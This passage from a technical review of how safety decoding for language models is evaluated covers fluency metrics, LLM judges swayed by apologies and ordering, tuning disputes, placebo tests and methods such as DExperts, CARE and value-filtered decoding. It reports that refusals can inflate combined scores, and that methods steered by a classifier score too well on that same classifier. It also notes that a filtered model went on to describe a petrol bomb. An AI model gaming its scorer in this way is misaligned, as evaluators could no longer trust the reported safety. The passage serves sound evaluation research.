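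The result for type-token ratio may not hold for better methods, because Macocco and colleagues warn that the ratio may not be sensitive enough to detect failures subtler than repeating the target concept. Shuffling the words of a good paragraph, for example, would ruin it without changing its ratio. The judge's instructions also gave "repetitive" as an example of text that deserves a zero for fluency, which makes a correlation with a repetition score more likely. Both correlations come from the concept task, so they don't show how well either score tracks fluency in detoxified text.

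### Combining fluency and diversity in one number

Since loops have low perplexity and low diversity, some researchers combine the two scores. Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, propose

FDR = (Distinct-2)² / ln(PPL)

They study written explanations of a model's predictions, such as why it rated someone a good credit risk. Their example of a connected narrative has a Distinct-2 of 0.92 and a perplexity of 15.1, for a score of 0.31. A list-like explanation has a much lower perplexity, 4.65, but a Distinct-2 of only 0.62, so it scores 0.25. The formula therefore ranks the narrative above the list, correcting the order that perplexity alone would give.

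The combined score does not detect uninformative text. To show that standard metrics can fail, Cedro and Martens wrote a passage of tautologies, including "the outcome is what it is". The passage has a Distinct-2 of 0.94 and a perplexity of 17.4, which give it a combined score of 0.31, the same as the good narrative's.

Stock refusals cause a worse problem for safety evaluations. The refusal "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" has a perfect Distinct-2 of 1. If a scoring model assigned this familiar sentence a perplexity of 3, the combined score would be 0.91, about three times that of the narrative. A method could therefore raise its average by refusing more often. Evaluators can reveal the cause of such a gain by reporting the two scores separately, along with the refusal rate.

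Cedro and Martens also use perplexity to measure coherence between sentences. They shuffle a text's sentences and calculate how much its perplexity rises. Shuffling keeps the words and length the same, so repetition and length have less influence on the result. Perplexity rose by 52% for the narrative and 40% for the list. On one of their six datasets, however, it rose by an average of 15% for explanations from a fixed template and 13% for those from a method designed to write narratives. The test may help explain a difference in coherence, but it isn't reliable enough to establish one.

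### The embedding coherence score

Many evaluators measure coherence as the cosine similarity between embeddings of the prompt and the response:

coherence = (e_x · e_y) / (|e_x| |e_y|)

Here e_x and e_y are the two embeddings. The score measures how similar the texts are in content. It does not directly measure whether the response is logical, is correct or answers the prompt. A response that copied the prompt exactly would get the maximum score of 1.

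Macocco and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.83 between this similarity score and the judge's ratings of how well responses followed the prompt. Average similarity was 0.15 for responses rated 0, 0.34 for those rated 1 and 0.50 for those rated 2. The standard deviations ranged from 0.11 to 0.19, so the groups overlapped, and the score is a poor guide to the rating of any single response.

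Their examples show that the score is higher when a text stays close to the prompt's wording. A dictionary-style definition of sound, in response to "Describe a sound", scored 0.66. The opening of a story about travellers packing up at sunset, in response to "Narrate a journey", scored only 0.33. The judge also tended to give such definitions full marks where human raters did not. Part of the 0.83 correlation may therefore come from an error that the score and the judge share.

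The same error can raise the scores of refusals. When asked to "Tell a secret", one model replied, "I don't have secrets to share." Macocco and colleagues cite this reply as one that does not follow the instruction but has a high similarity to it because it restates the request.

For harmful prompts, the score can rank responses in the opposite order from the one an evaluator would want. If a user asks for an insulting poem about a colleague's accent, a poem that complies and a refusal that repeats the request both stay on topic. A response that suggests talking to the colleague about the real disagreement will probably score lower because it moves away from the prompt's content, although it may be the most helpful of the three. A safety method can therefore lower the score by redirecting harmful requests well, or raise it by refusing in more detail.

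The score is more informative on harmless prompts if the evaluator excludes refusals. It also helps to pair each response with a random prompt from the same set and recalculate the average similarity. If the real pairs score hardly higher than the random ones, the responses have little to do with their particular prompts.

### Language models as judges

An LLM judge can assess things that word counts and embeddings miss, but the result depends on what the judge is asked. *DESTEIN* asks its judge to choose the better of two continuations based on both low toxicity and natural flow. *Contrastive Perplexity for Controlled Generation* asks which option is best at being both non-toxic and meaningful. A safety method can win either comparison on toxicity alone, so a win is not evidence of better writing. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) asks for separate ratings of toxicity, fluency and diversity,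 but its judge sees all 25 continuations together and gives the three ratings in one reply, so a strong impression of toxicity could influence the fluency rating.

Judges also react to surface features. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 models as judges of which of two responses was safer. In one test, the responses differed only in that one began with an apology. A fair judge would call this a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic version by a net 97 percentage points, and Command R preferred the version without the apology by a net 49 points.

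In a more realistic test, the researchers compared responses from different models and measured how much changing the format shifted the win rate.

| Change | Largest shift in win rate |
|---|---|
| Swapping the order of the responses | 29 points |
| Adding an apology | 15 points |
| Adding a fake source | 8 points |
| Rewording at greater length | 2 points |

Earlier research found that judges prefer longer answers, but those answers often contained more information. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant kept the meaning the same, the preference almost disappeared. Their judges date from 2024 or earlier and rated safety rather than fluency, so the exact figures may not apply to newer models or to other questions. The apology result still matters here because safety methods often add apologies, and evaluators cannot assume that a judge will ignore them.

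Some judges do not score toxic text. In the toxicity task of Macocco and colleagues, the judge often returned no score for following the prompt, which they attribute to its internal safeguards. Missing scores can bias a comparison even if the remaining scores are correct. Suppose 20 of 100 unconstrained responses are toxic but perfectly fluent, with a true score of 2, and the other 80 average 1.70. The true average is 1.76, but it falls to 1.70 if the judge skips the toxic responses. A constrained system with an average of 1.73 would seem more fluent than the unconstrained one, although it is less fluent. Evaluators should report the share of missing scores for each system and have people rate a sample of the skipped texts.

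Checking a judge's agreement with humans is necessary but not sufficient. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that their judges agreed with the majority of three trained annotators 62% to 71% of the time, and that judges with higher agreement were not reliably less swayed by surface features. A panel of three judges with opposing biases did better than most single judges, though apologies and the order of the responses still affected its verdicts. Even at temperature zero, up to 5.7% of individual verdicts changed between repeated runs, but overall win rates moved by less than one point.

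Validation should therefore compare the judge's ratings with human ratings separately for each system, because an overall kappa can hide a judge that rates one system too high and another too low. In the study by Macocco and colleagues, human and judge scores for fluency differed by 0.17 points on average. If two systems' average scores differ by less than that, a consistent error by the judge could explain the gap. About 200 human-rated texts per system, with some rated by two people, would show whether the judge's errors favour one system. The evaluator should also run each paired comparison in both orders and test the judge on identical texts with and without an apology.

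### Task accuracy and human comparison

A fluent answer can be wrong, and neither perplexity nor a fluency rating will reveal the error. Tasks with checkable answers, such as maths problems and short programs, measure the loss of correctness directly. For example, the type checker tested by Biagiola and colleagues led a model to write a program that compiled but gave wrong answers. Multiple-choice tests are less suitable because, as Macocco and colleagues point out, the model only has to pick an option, so the tests cannot show how an intervention changes generated text. The tasks should also be harmless, so that a safety method that works correctly would not interfere.

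Human comparison is the best evidence on whether readers notice a difference. Raters should see two responses to the same prompt in random order, without knowing which system wrote which. If the study is about writing quality, both responses should be harmless, because people may mark down an insult for reasons unrelated to its fluency. It also helps to ask about fluency and coherence separately, as Kwak and colleagues did, since their raters found a difference in one but not the other.

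The following would be a reasonable minimum for most safety methods.

| Quality | Measure | Sample per system |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Ratings by a validated judge that sees one response at a time and no other criterion | 500 responses to harmless prompts |
| Relevance | A separate rating of whether the response does what the prompt asks | The same 500 responses |
| Correctness | Accuracy on tasks that require a written answer | 500 questions |
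| Overall quality | Blind human comparison with the unconstrained system | 200 pairs |
| Signs of collapse | Perplexity, reported with length and repetition | All responses |

With 200 pairs and no ties, the margin of error is about ±7 percentage points, so a 60% preference for one system would be distinguishable from an even split but a 55% preference would not. For harmful prompts, raters should judge relevance by whether the response handled the request appropriately, so that a good refusal counts as a success. Perplexity is more stable if the evaluator averages the logarithms before converting back, because otherwise a few odd texts can dominate the result. In the Wikipedia test by Wang and colleagues, the average perplexity was 412, with a standard deviation of 3,546.

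## Setting up a fair comparison

Even with sound metrics, an evaluator can credit a safety method with an improvement that came from a higher temperature, extra tuning or a different random sample. Taking these steps in order can rule out most of these errors.

| Step | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Run the unconstrained model on the same prompts | Relying on a baseline from a different experiment |
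| Use the same decoding settings for both systems | Mistaking an effect of temperature or truncation for an effect of the constraint |
| Give every method equal tuning | Favouring the method with the most chances to score well by luck |
| Compare curves of safety against quality | Choosing the one strength at which a method looks best |
| Score safety with a classifier the method did not use | Counting a method's skill at satisfying one classifier as safety |
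| Report benign and unsafe prompts separately, with intervals | Hiding damage to ordinary responses, or treating noise as an effect |
| Resample the unconstrained model on any selected prompts | Crediting the method with changes due to chance |
| Add a placebo intervention | Crediting the safety signal with the effect of any disturbance |

### Matching the baseline

Both systems need the same token limit and the same number of continuations per prompt. The number of continuations matters because many papers report a toxic rate, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. If each continuation has a 5% chance of being toxic, the toxic rate is 14% with three continuations per prompt and 72% with 25.

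Figures copied from earlier papers were often measured under different conditions. When Ko and colleagues tested their detoxification method, SASA, they took the results for several rival methods from an earlier paper. Their table lists a perplexity on non-toxic prompts of 6.62 for unconstrained GPT-2 Large and 32.41 for DExperts. But *DESTEIN* reports 24.9 for the same unconstrained model on non-toxic prompts, so different settings may explain much of the gap between GPT-2 Large and DExperts in Ko and colleagues' table.

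Decoding settings also change how much a model repeats itself. In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026) studied DRY, a sampler that penalises any token that would extend a copy of earlier text. They measured the share of steps at which the new token continues a run of at least four tokens that has appeared before, which we call the copying rate here. The table shows averages for two small models.

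| Decoding settings | Without DRY | With DRY | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 0.106 | 0.059 | 44% |
| Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.9 | 0.136 | 0.079 | 42% |

An evaluator who compared DRY at temperature 1 with the baseline at 0.7 would report a 57% reduction. The opposite mismatch would give 25%.

*When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) explains why cautious settings encourage loops. Each time a phrase repeats, the model generally becomes more confident that it will repeat again. Once a repeated token reaches a probability of 0.9, top-p sampling with p = 0.9 discards every alternative. If this happens at every token in the phrase, the loop cannot end. Greedy decoding discards the alternatives earlier, when the repeated token becomes the most probable one.

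Chen and Wang had Llama 3.1 8B write 360 structured outputs, such as tables and lists, with each sampler. At the default temperature of 0.6 with top-p 0.9, 54 outputs looped until they reached the length limit. Adding DRY reduced this to 32, and sampling at temperature 1 without truncation eliminated the loops. A safety method tested only at temperature 1 could therefore get credit for an improvement that came from the sampling settings. Outputs at temperature 1 were also less complete, containing 46.7% of the requested items on average, compared with 66.1% at the default settings. If a safety method produces less repetition than greedy decoding, evaluators should repeat the comparison with sampling, because the gain may disappear.

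### Equal tuning and the min-p dispute

If a researcher tries ten equally good settings of a method, and each accuracy score has an independent random error of about 1.5 points, the best score will be about 2.3 points too high on average. A rival method tested at only one setting gets no such advantage. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) presented min-p sampling, a decoding method, as improving both quality and diversity. Uneven tuning was one of several issues in a dispute over the method.

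Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the most probable token's, so the cutoff rises and falls with the top token's probability. In the neighbour example, where "kind" has a probability of 0.50, a fraction of 0.25 sets the cutoff at 0.125 and removes only "vermin". Nguyen and colleagues argue that min-p keeps text coherent at high temperatures, where top-p lets in too many unlikely tokens. In their tests at temperature 1.5, Mistral 7B solved 18.4% of school maths problems with min-p and 0.7% with top-p. They tried 20 settings of each sampler and found that min-p gave better combinations of accuracy and diversity among correct answers. They also had 54 people rate stories by Llama 3 70B, and min-p scored higher than top-p overall.

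Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) re-analysed this evidence in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* and found that the original paper had left out a third of the human ratings, those for sampling without truncation. It had also pooled all the settings into one statistical test. One of those settings was top-p with p = 0.1, which often leaves only one token to choose from. At temperature 1, its stories scored 2.40 out of 10 for diversity, compared with 5.83 for min-p at the corresponding setting.

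Schaeffer and colleagues instead ran 12 separate tests on the higher-diversity settings. Min-p was significantly better in five, but after correction for multiple tests, only its quality advantage over plain sampling at temperature 3 remained significant. Nguyen and colleagues later ran a second human study with different top-p settings, stories and rating criteria, and say it supports their findings. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p led only under conditions where it scored lower than it did elsewhere.

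To equalise tuning, Schaeffer and colleagues ran four samplers on the same maths benchmark at 31 temperatures, with six truncation settings for each sampler that truncates. They drew equal numbers of settings at random for each sampler and compared each sampler's best score. Min-p was largely indistinguishable from the others, although it scored higher for 2 of 12 models with the standard prompt format. In the original min-p paper's creative writing test, which used an LLM judge, min-p received about twice as much tuning as top-p and ten times as much as plain sampling. The paper also reported the higher of two win rates for min-p (52.01% instead of 50.14%) and the lower of two for top-p (50.07% instead of 50.43%). The revised version gives 50.43% for top-p.

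There is still some evidence that min-p tolerates high temperatures better than other samplers. Schaeffer and colleagues accept this but point out that all samplers perform worse at high temperatures. In the maths test, min-p scored 18.4% at temperature 1.5, about half the 36.1% that top-p scored at 0.7. Nguyen and colleagues defend comparisons at fixed temperatures because, they argue, users often choose a temperature first. Min-p may well help someone committed to a high temperature, but the evidence does not show that it beats a well-tuned alternative. However, the large experiment in the re-analysis measured only accuracy, on one benchmark, so it did not test whether min-p offers a better balance of accuracy and diversity.

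### Comparing whole curves

Most safety methods have a strength setting, and the same value can have different effects in different methods. Ko and colleagues compared SASA with RAD, which favours tokens that a separate reward model scores as less toxic. Both methods have a strength setting called β. The table shows their results for GPT-2 Large on non-toxic prompts. Toxicity is the highest score among 25 continuations of each prompt, averaged over prompts.

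| β | RAD toxicity | RAD perplexity | SASA toxicity | SASA perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.211 | 6.94 | 0.191 | 10.16 |
| 100 | 0.184 | 7.54 | 0.152 | 11.12 |
| 500 | 0.114 | 10.05 | 0.083 | 12.12 |

SASA is less toxic in every row, but at a perplexity of about 10, RAD is less toxic, with a score of 0.114 against SASA's 0.191. SASA reaches a lower toxicity than any tested version of RAD, though at a higher perplexity. No RAD setting reached that range, so we don't know which method is better there.

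The curves for two methods can also cross. With Llama 2 and prompts chosen to provoke toxicity, RAD did better at a perplexity of about 6.8 and SASA did better at about 7.2. A comparison using one setting per method could have favored either. Evaluators should therefore test each method at about five strengths, plot safety against quality, and compare quality at a level of safety chosen in advance. Judged fluency would be a better measure for the quality axis than perplexity, given perplexity's flaws.

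### Independent and up-to-date safety scores

A method that uses a classifier to guide generation can exploit the classifier's mistakes, so that classifier will tend to score it too favourably. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) checked for this in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*. Their method, TIDE, repeatedly adjusts the numerical representation of the prompt until Perspective, an online toxicity scorer, scores the response below 0.5. They then scored the same responses with Detoxify, an open-source classifier. The table compares TIDE with the RAD setting closest to it in perplexity.

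| Model | Perspective: TIDE | Perspective: RAD | Detoxify: TIDE | Detoxify: RAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.156 | 0.209 | 0.114 | 0.121 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.184 | 0.194 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.144 | 0.275 | 0.091 | 0.237 |

On GPT-2, TIDE's toxicity was 25% lower than RAD's according to Perspective but only 6% lower according to Detoxify. The advantage persisted on Qwen3. TIDE's toxic rate on GPT-2 was 0.3%, largely because its stopping rule uses the same scorer and 0.5 threshold as the toxic rate. A second classifier may share some of the first one's errors, so people should also label a sample of responses.

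Online scorers also change over time, so the same text can receive different scores in different years. Ko and colleagues acknowledge that the results they copied may come from older versions of Perspective. Saglam and Kalogerias avoided this problem by rerunning every baseline and scoring all the outputs again. Other evaluators can also rescore the outputs if researchers publish their generated texts and the date of scoring.

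SASA was much weaker in Saglam and Kalogerias's rerun than Ko and colleagues had reported. In the original paper, SASA reduced Llama 2's toxicity on the provocative prompts from 0.87 to 0.426, while RAD reduced it to 0.481. Saglam and Kalogerias used the original team's code on newer models and GPT-2 Large. The table shows toxicity for GPT-2, with perplexity in brackets. The columns differ in temperature and number of samples, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

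| Method | Temperature 0.1, 3 samples | Temperature 1, 25 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.591 (4.13) | 0.912 (7.66) |
| RAD, β = 75 | 0.159 (6.25) | 0.401 (11.30) |
| SASA, β = 50 | 0.580 (4.18) | 0.501 (11.53) |
| SASA, β = 100 | 0.579 (4.20) | 0.448 (13.57) |

Saglam and Kalogerias attribute SASA's failure at low temperature to the decoding settings rather than to changes in Perspective. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 turns odds of 10 to 1 against a safer token into odds of ten billion to one. If SASA multiplied the safer token's odds by 100, that token would become the more likely choice at temperature 1 but remain very unlikely at 0.1. At temperature 1, SASA did reduce GPT-2's toxicity, but less than RAD did at a similar perplexity.

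The rerun shows that SASA's benefit depends heavily on temperature and the model. On Qwen3 4B at temperature 1, SASA with β = 100 reduced toxicity only from 0.589 to 0.558. The rerun did not include Llama 2, so it does not directly contradict the original result for that model.

### Separate results and honest intervals

Safety methods can affect output differently on ordinary and provocative prompts. In tests by Ko and colleagues, SASA at β = 500 raised Llama 2's perplexity by 48% on non-toxic prompts and 36% on provocative ones, while RAD raised it by 25% and 39%. A single average would hide that SASA reduced fluency more where there was less harm to prevent. The larger prompt set can also dominate a pooled average. Saglam and Kalogerias used 23,679 prompts from BOLD, on which the models were rarely toxic, and 1,199 provocative ones, so BOLD would have made up 95% of the combined average.

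Each result also needs a confidence interval that treats the prompt, not the response, as the unit of sampling. Continuations of the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so extra continuations add less information than extra prompts. If results for the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, then 100 prompts with 25 continuations each carry about as much information as 190 independent responses. The bootstrap is a simple way to calculate the interval. The evaluator draws prompts at random with replacement, keeping all of each prompt's continuations, and recalculates the difference between the systems. After repeating this a thousand times, the evaluator reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

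The interval should be for the difference between the two systems, because both answer the same prompts and share much of their variation. Across their three main models, Weidmann and colleagues found a copying rate of 0.124 without DRY (interval 0.087 to 0.160) and 0.065 with it (interval 0.045 to 0.085). These intervals almost touch, but the interval for the paired reduction was 0.041 to 0.075, well above zero.

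### When resampling looks like a repair

Some evaluators test a safety method only on prompts that have already produced an unsafe answer. Suppose every prompt has a 30% chance of producing an unsafe answer, and the evaluator samples one answer per prompt and keeps the prompts whose answers were unsafe. If the unconstrained model answers those prompts again, about 70% of the new answers will be safe without any intervention, because each still has a 30% chance of being unsafe.

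A method that produces safe answers to 80% of the kept prompts has reduced the unsafe rate from 30% to 20%. Comparing its answers with the original ones would suggest a fall from 100% to 20%.

In practice, some prompts are riskier than others, and the selection favours the riskier ones. If p is a prompt's chance of producing an unsafe answer, the expected unsafe rate when the model answers the kept prompts again is

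average(p²) / average(p)

with both averages taken over all the original prompts. If one prompt in ten has p = 0.9 and the rest have p = 0.1, the rate is 0.09/0.18, or 50%. The evaluator cannot know this figure in advance, so the remedy is to discard the answers used for selection and draw new ones from both systems. The same problem affects side benefits. If an evaluator picks prompts because the first answer was repetitive or incoherent, a second answer will usually be better without any help.

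This effect does not arise under deterministic decoding, because the model gives the same answer every time. Each prompt's p is then either 0 or 1, so the unconstrained model fails again on every kept prompt and the formula gives 100%. Small numerical differences between runs can change a few greedy answers, so the baseline is worth running twice. Under either kind of decoding, a test restricted to earlier failures will miss any safe answers that the method makes unsafe, so the evaluator should include a random sample of the other prompts.

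### The placebo test

A safety method might reduce repetition just because it interrupts the text. If a model is repeating itself, blocking the next token can break the loop, whatever the reason for blocking it. A placebo test checks for this by intervening as often and as strongly as the safety method, but at arbitrary points. If the placebo reduces repetition by the same amount, the reduction does not depend on the safety signal.

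The DRY study provides a useful model, although DRY targets repetition rather than harm. When the next token would extend a copied run of n tokens, DRY subtracts a penalty from its logit:

penalty = 0.8 × 1.75^(n − 2), for n of at least 2

A run of four copied tokens gives a penalty of 2.45, which divides the next copied token's weight by about 12. A run of eight gives a penalty of 23, which makes another copied token almost impossible. Matching stops at line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks, so that DRY does not penalise ordinary formatting.

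Weidmann and colleagues tuned all methods on 72 prompts with equal search budgets and tested them on another 168. The prompts included dialogues likely to cause loops, tasks that require repetition, and harmless controls. They ran three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on these prompts, using three random seeds. The placebo intervened as often as DRY, but on randomly chosen tokens. The table includes MAUVE, which measures how closely a collection of generated texts resembles a human-written collection.

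| Condition | Copying rate | Distinct-4 | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.124 | 0.958 | 0.077 |
| Placebo | 0.121 | 0.957 | 0.085 |
| DRY | 0.065 | 0.975 | 0.095 |

The placebo left the copying rate and Distinct-4 almost unchanged, so DRY's effect on them probably comes from detecting copied text. The result for MAUVE is less clear, because the placebo achieved nearly half of DRY's gain. On the 7-billion-parameter model, it even scored higher than DRY (0.099 versus 0.091, compared with 0.063 for no intervention). Without the placebo, the whole gain might have looked like a benefit of DRY.

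The placebo may also have been too weak. Weidmann and colleagues describe it as matched in strength, but the settings they list include only a matched rate and random tokens. A penalty of 2.45 reduces a token's probability from 0.9 to 0.44, but the same penalty on a token with a probability of 0.0001 changes almost nothing. Most tokens in a vocabulary are very unlikely, so a placebo that penalizes tokens picked from the whole vocabulary would barely change the text.

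Passing a placebo test does not show that a method is harmless. Weidmann and colleagues found that DRY barely changed Llama 3 70B's accuracy on a school maths benchmark, which was 92.0% with DRY and 92.1% without it. Chen and Wang tested smaller models on the same benchmark and a harder one, and found that DRY reduced accuracy by 2.5 to 14.2 points. They attribute the drop to DRY's penalty on short matches, since mathematical working often reuses the same expressions.

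To build a placebo for a safety method, the evaluator should record how often the method intervenes and how far each intervention moves the next-token distribution, measured by KL divergence. The placebo should match both figures separately for benign and unsafe prompts, because the method may intervene far more often on the unsafe ones.

| Safety method | Placebo |
|---|---|
| Token masking | Block random tokens with the same total probability |
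| Adding a vector to hidden states | Add a random vector, scaled to give the same KL divergence |
| Rolling back after a failed check | Roll back at random sentence endings, equally often |

A single random vector might help or harm the text by chance, so the evaluator should average results over several. Suppose 10% of unconstrained responses loop, compared with 7% under the placebo and 6% under the safety method. Three of the four percentage points of improvement would come from disturbing the text, and at most one from the safety signal.

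## What safety decoding costs in quality and variety

In published results, the damage safety decoding does to text ranges from almost none to near-total collapse. Both extremes come from the same basic technique, which steers the decoder away from words scored highly by a second model that tends to write harmful text. The damage depends more on how the decoder steers, and how often, than on which named method it uses.

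### How DExperts kept its variety

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, fine-tuned two copies of GPT-2 on online comments. The anti-expert learned from about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic, and the expert from 1.4 million that no annotator had marked. DExperts adds the difference between their logits to the logits z of the original model:

softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

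The method multiplies each token's probability by (P⁺/P⁻)^α and rescales the results, where P⁺ and P⁻ are the probabilities from the expert and the anti-expert. The main test used GPT-2 Large, α = 2 and 10,000 non-toxic prompts, with 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens per prompt. Toxicity in the table is the highest score among each prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over prompts.

| System | Toxicity | Perplexity | Distinct-2 | Distinct-3 |
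|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.527 | 25.5 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| DExperts with both models | 0.314 | 32.4 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| DExperts with the anti-expert only | 0.352 | 52.0 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

With both the expert and the anti-expert, Distinct-n hardly changed, and human raters found the text as fluent as GPT-2's. With the anti-expert alone, perplexity doubled and Distinct-3 fell by 14%. Part of that fall could come from shorter text, because Distinct-3 is the number of distinct three-token sequences divided by the total number of tokens. A 20-token continuation can score at most 0.90, and a 10-token one at most 0.80.

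Liu and colleagues suggest that the contrast between the original model and the anti-expert is less effective. An invented example shows how this can happen. When there is no expert, the original model takes its place, and the formula becomes

softmax((1 + α)z − αz⁻)

With α = 2, this cubes the original probability and divides the result by the square of the anti-expert's. Suppose online commenters complain a lot, so both fine-tuned models overuse "loud", but only the anti-expert often writes "vermin".

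| Next word | Original model | Expert | Anti-expert | Result with both | Result with anti-expert only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kind | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| quiet | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| loud | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.004 |
| vermin | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.0003 | 0.002 |

When decoding uses both the expert and the anti-expert, the tendency they share cancels out, and the result is almost the same as exact conditioning. Using the anti-expert alone nearly eliminates the harmless word "loud", and the effective number of options drops to 2.0, compared with 2.7 for the full method.

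As another safeguard, DExperts applies top-p truncation to the original model's probabilities before adding the difference, so it can never bring back a word to which the original model gave a very low probability. Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025) note in *UNIDETOX* that text from contrastive decoding often lacks coherence and correct grammar, so they first apply the min-p rule to the original model's probabilities.

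### How subtraction can destroy the text

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, measured a far larger loss in a pilot study. They took the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and subtracted the logits of an uncensored version, which they had also instructed to obey every command. The subtraction applied to every token of every response:

softmax(z − αz⁻)

On prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset for testing safety, the share of harmful responses fell from 12.28% to 6.55% as α rose from 0 to 1. On prompts that the unmodified model had already answered safely, the quality score fell from 64.5 to nearly 0. This score measures how often a GPT-4o judge preferred the response to one written by GPT-4o.

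The formula accounts for much of this collapse. In the anti-expert version of DExperts, the weights on the two models are 1 + α and −α, which add up to one, so the probabilities don't change when both models give the same next-token probabilities. In the pilot study the weights add up to 1 − α, so when the models agree, each probability P becomes proportional to P^(1−α), which is equivalent to dividing the temperature by 1 − α. Setting α to 0.5 doubles the temperature, and setting it to 0.75 quadruples it. At α = 1, every token in the vocabulary becomes equally likely.

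Two versions of one model probably agree on most words of a harmless answer, which would explain why answers that needed no correction lost so much quality. The published formula also has no plausibility filter before the subtraction. The decoder limits itself to 20 tokens, but it picks them using the distorted scores. The near-zero quality is therefore a good reason to be wary of this form of subtraction, but weak evidence about contrastive decoding in general. Some of the safety gain may even come from the damage to the text, because the classifier that counted harmful responses was instructed to ignore vague ones.

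### Intervening only after an alarm

Hu and colleagues respond with CARE, a system that changes text only when a guard model flags it. CARE holds the newest 40 tokens in a buffer hidden from the user, and the guard checks the response after every 20 new tokens. If the guard flags the text, CARE deletes the buffer, restores the model's earlier internal state and writes a replacement. After five failed attempts, CARE continues anyway, so it does not strictly enforce the safety constraint.

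The replacement can come from any decoding method. Hu and colleagues propose one called introspection, in which the model receives its own flagged text with an instruction to criticise it, starting with the words "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized". This criticism becomes part of the response, and the model continues from there.

| Method | Harmful responses | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding on every token, α = 1 | 6.55% | near 0 |
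| Rollback, then ordinary sampling | 10.06% | 58.3 |
| Rollback, then contrastive decoding, α = 1 | 4.57% | 49.6 |
| Rollback, then introspection | 4.53% | 56.0 |

Restricting contrastive decoding to flagged passages preserved most of the quality. Compared with the control, which simply tries again with ordinary sampling, introspection cut harmful responses by more than half and lowered quality by 2.4 points. The safety figures are biased in CARE's favour because the same classifier triggers its rollbacks and counts the harmful responses. A different model scored quality, but the added apologies may have affected its scores.

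Value-filtered decoding limits how often it interferes with a safe answer. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) defines the value V of a partial response as the probability that the model, left to continue, will finish safely. This is the factor c(x) that token masking leaves out. The decoder redraws any token that would take V below a threshold τ. If 40 candidates fail, it uses the one with the highest V.

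Suppose the unfiltered model answers a given prompt safely with probability p. The chance that the filter interferes with a response that would have been safe is then at most

[τ / (1 − τ)] × [(1 − p) / p]

The proof tracks the odds of an unsafe ending, (1 − V)/V, as the response grows. These odds start at (1 − p)/p. Among responses that end safely, the expected odds after the next token always equal the current odds. A nonnegative quantity with this property has at most a 1/k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value. The filter acts only when the odds exceed (1 − τ)/τ, which gives the bound. With τ = 0.3 and p = 0.9, the filter disturbs at most 4.8% of safe responses. With p = 0.5, the limit rises to 43%, so the bound is weakest for prompts where the model is most often unsafe.

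V is unknown in practice, so Einbinder and colleagues estimate it from the model's hidden states with a small network. The bound above does not cover estimates, so they choose the threshold from data. They collect safe responses, record the lowest estimated value in each, and pick a threshold that only a chosen share of these lowest values fall below. On average, the filter will then disturb no more than that share of safe responses to similar prompts, even if the estimates are poor. Poor estimates force a lower threshold, which makes the filter less effective.

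The table gives results on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations about helpful and harmful requests. An LLM judged whether each response was harmless and whether it was helpful.

| Permitted disturbance of safe responses | Identical to the unfiltered response | Harmless | Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 84% | not listed |
| 5% | 83.2% | 83.0% | 50.0% |
| 25% | 63.6% | 89.5% | 47.5% |
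| 45% | 44.2% | 93.5% | 45.0% |
| 65% | 31.4% | 96.0% | 43.0% |
| 85% | 12.8% | 96.0% | 42.0% |

At the 5% setting, the filter left five in six responses unchanged but made the output no safer. The clear safety gains came at settings that changed more than a third of responses. Similarly, on BeaverTails, the 5% setting left 85.2% of responses unchanged and produced no measurable gain in safety.

The 5% row also shows that changing an unsafe response does not necessarily make it safe. If the filter changed 5% of safe responses, about 80% of all responses were both safe and unchanged. Only about 3% can then have been unsafe and unchanged, so the filter must have changed most of the unsafe ones. These changes helped so little because a low threshold accepts replacement tokens that still leave a high chance of an unsafe ending.

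Helpfulness fell by eight points between the mildest and strongest settings, but some of that drop was intended, because the judge's instructions counted refusing a harmful request, or even offering a safe alternative, as unhelpful. Among safe outputs alone, a more informative comparison, three rival methods (ARGS, controlled decoding and CARDS) lost helpfulness, while the filter showed no significant loss.

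The competing methods also changed every response, but this is weaker evidence against them than it seems. A second sample from the unconstrained model would rarely match a long response word for word either, and it would be just as good on average.

A needless intervention can also make a response less safe. Einbinder and colleagues give several examples. In one, the unfiltered model declined to explain how to make a petrol bomb and suggested safer topics, but the filtered version went on to describe a petrol bomb.

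### Penalising distance from the model

A method can also steer every token, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. MISVO, by Entesari and colleagues, adds a vector to the hidden state at each position just before the model computes logits. For each prompt, it generates a batch of responses, scores them with a reward model, adjusts the vectors towards higher rewards and repeats.

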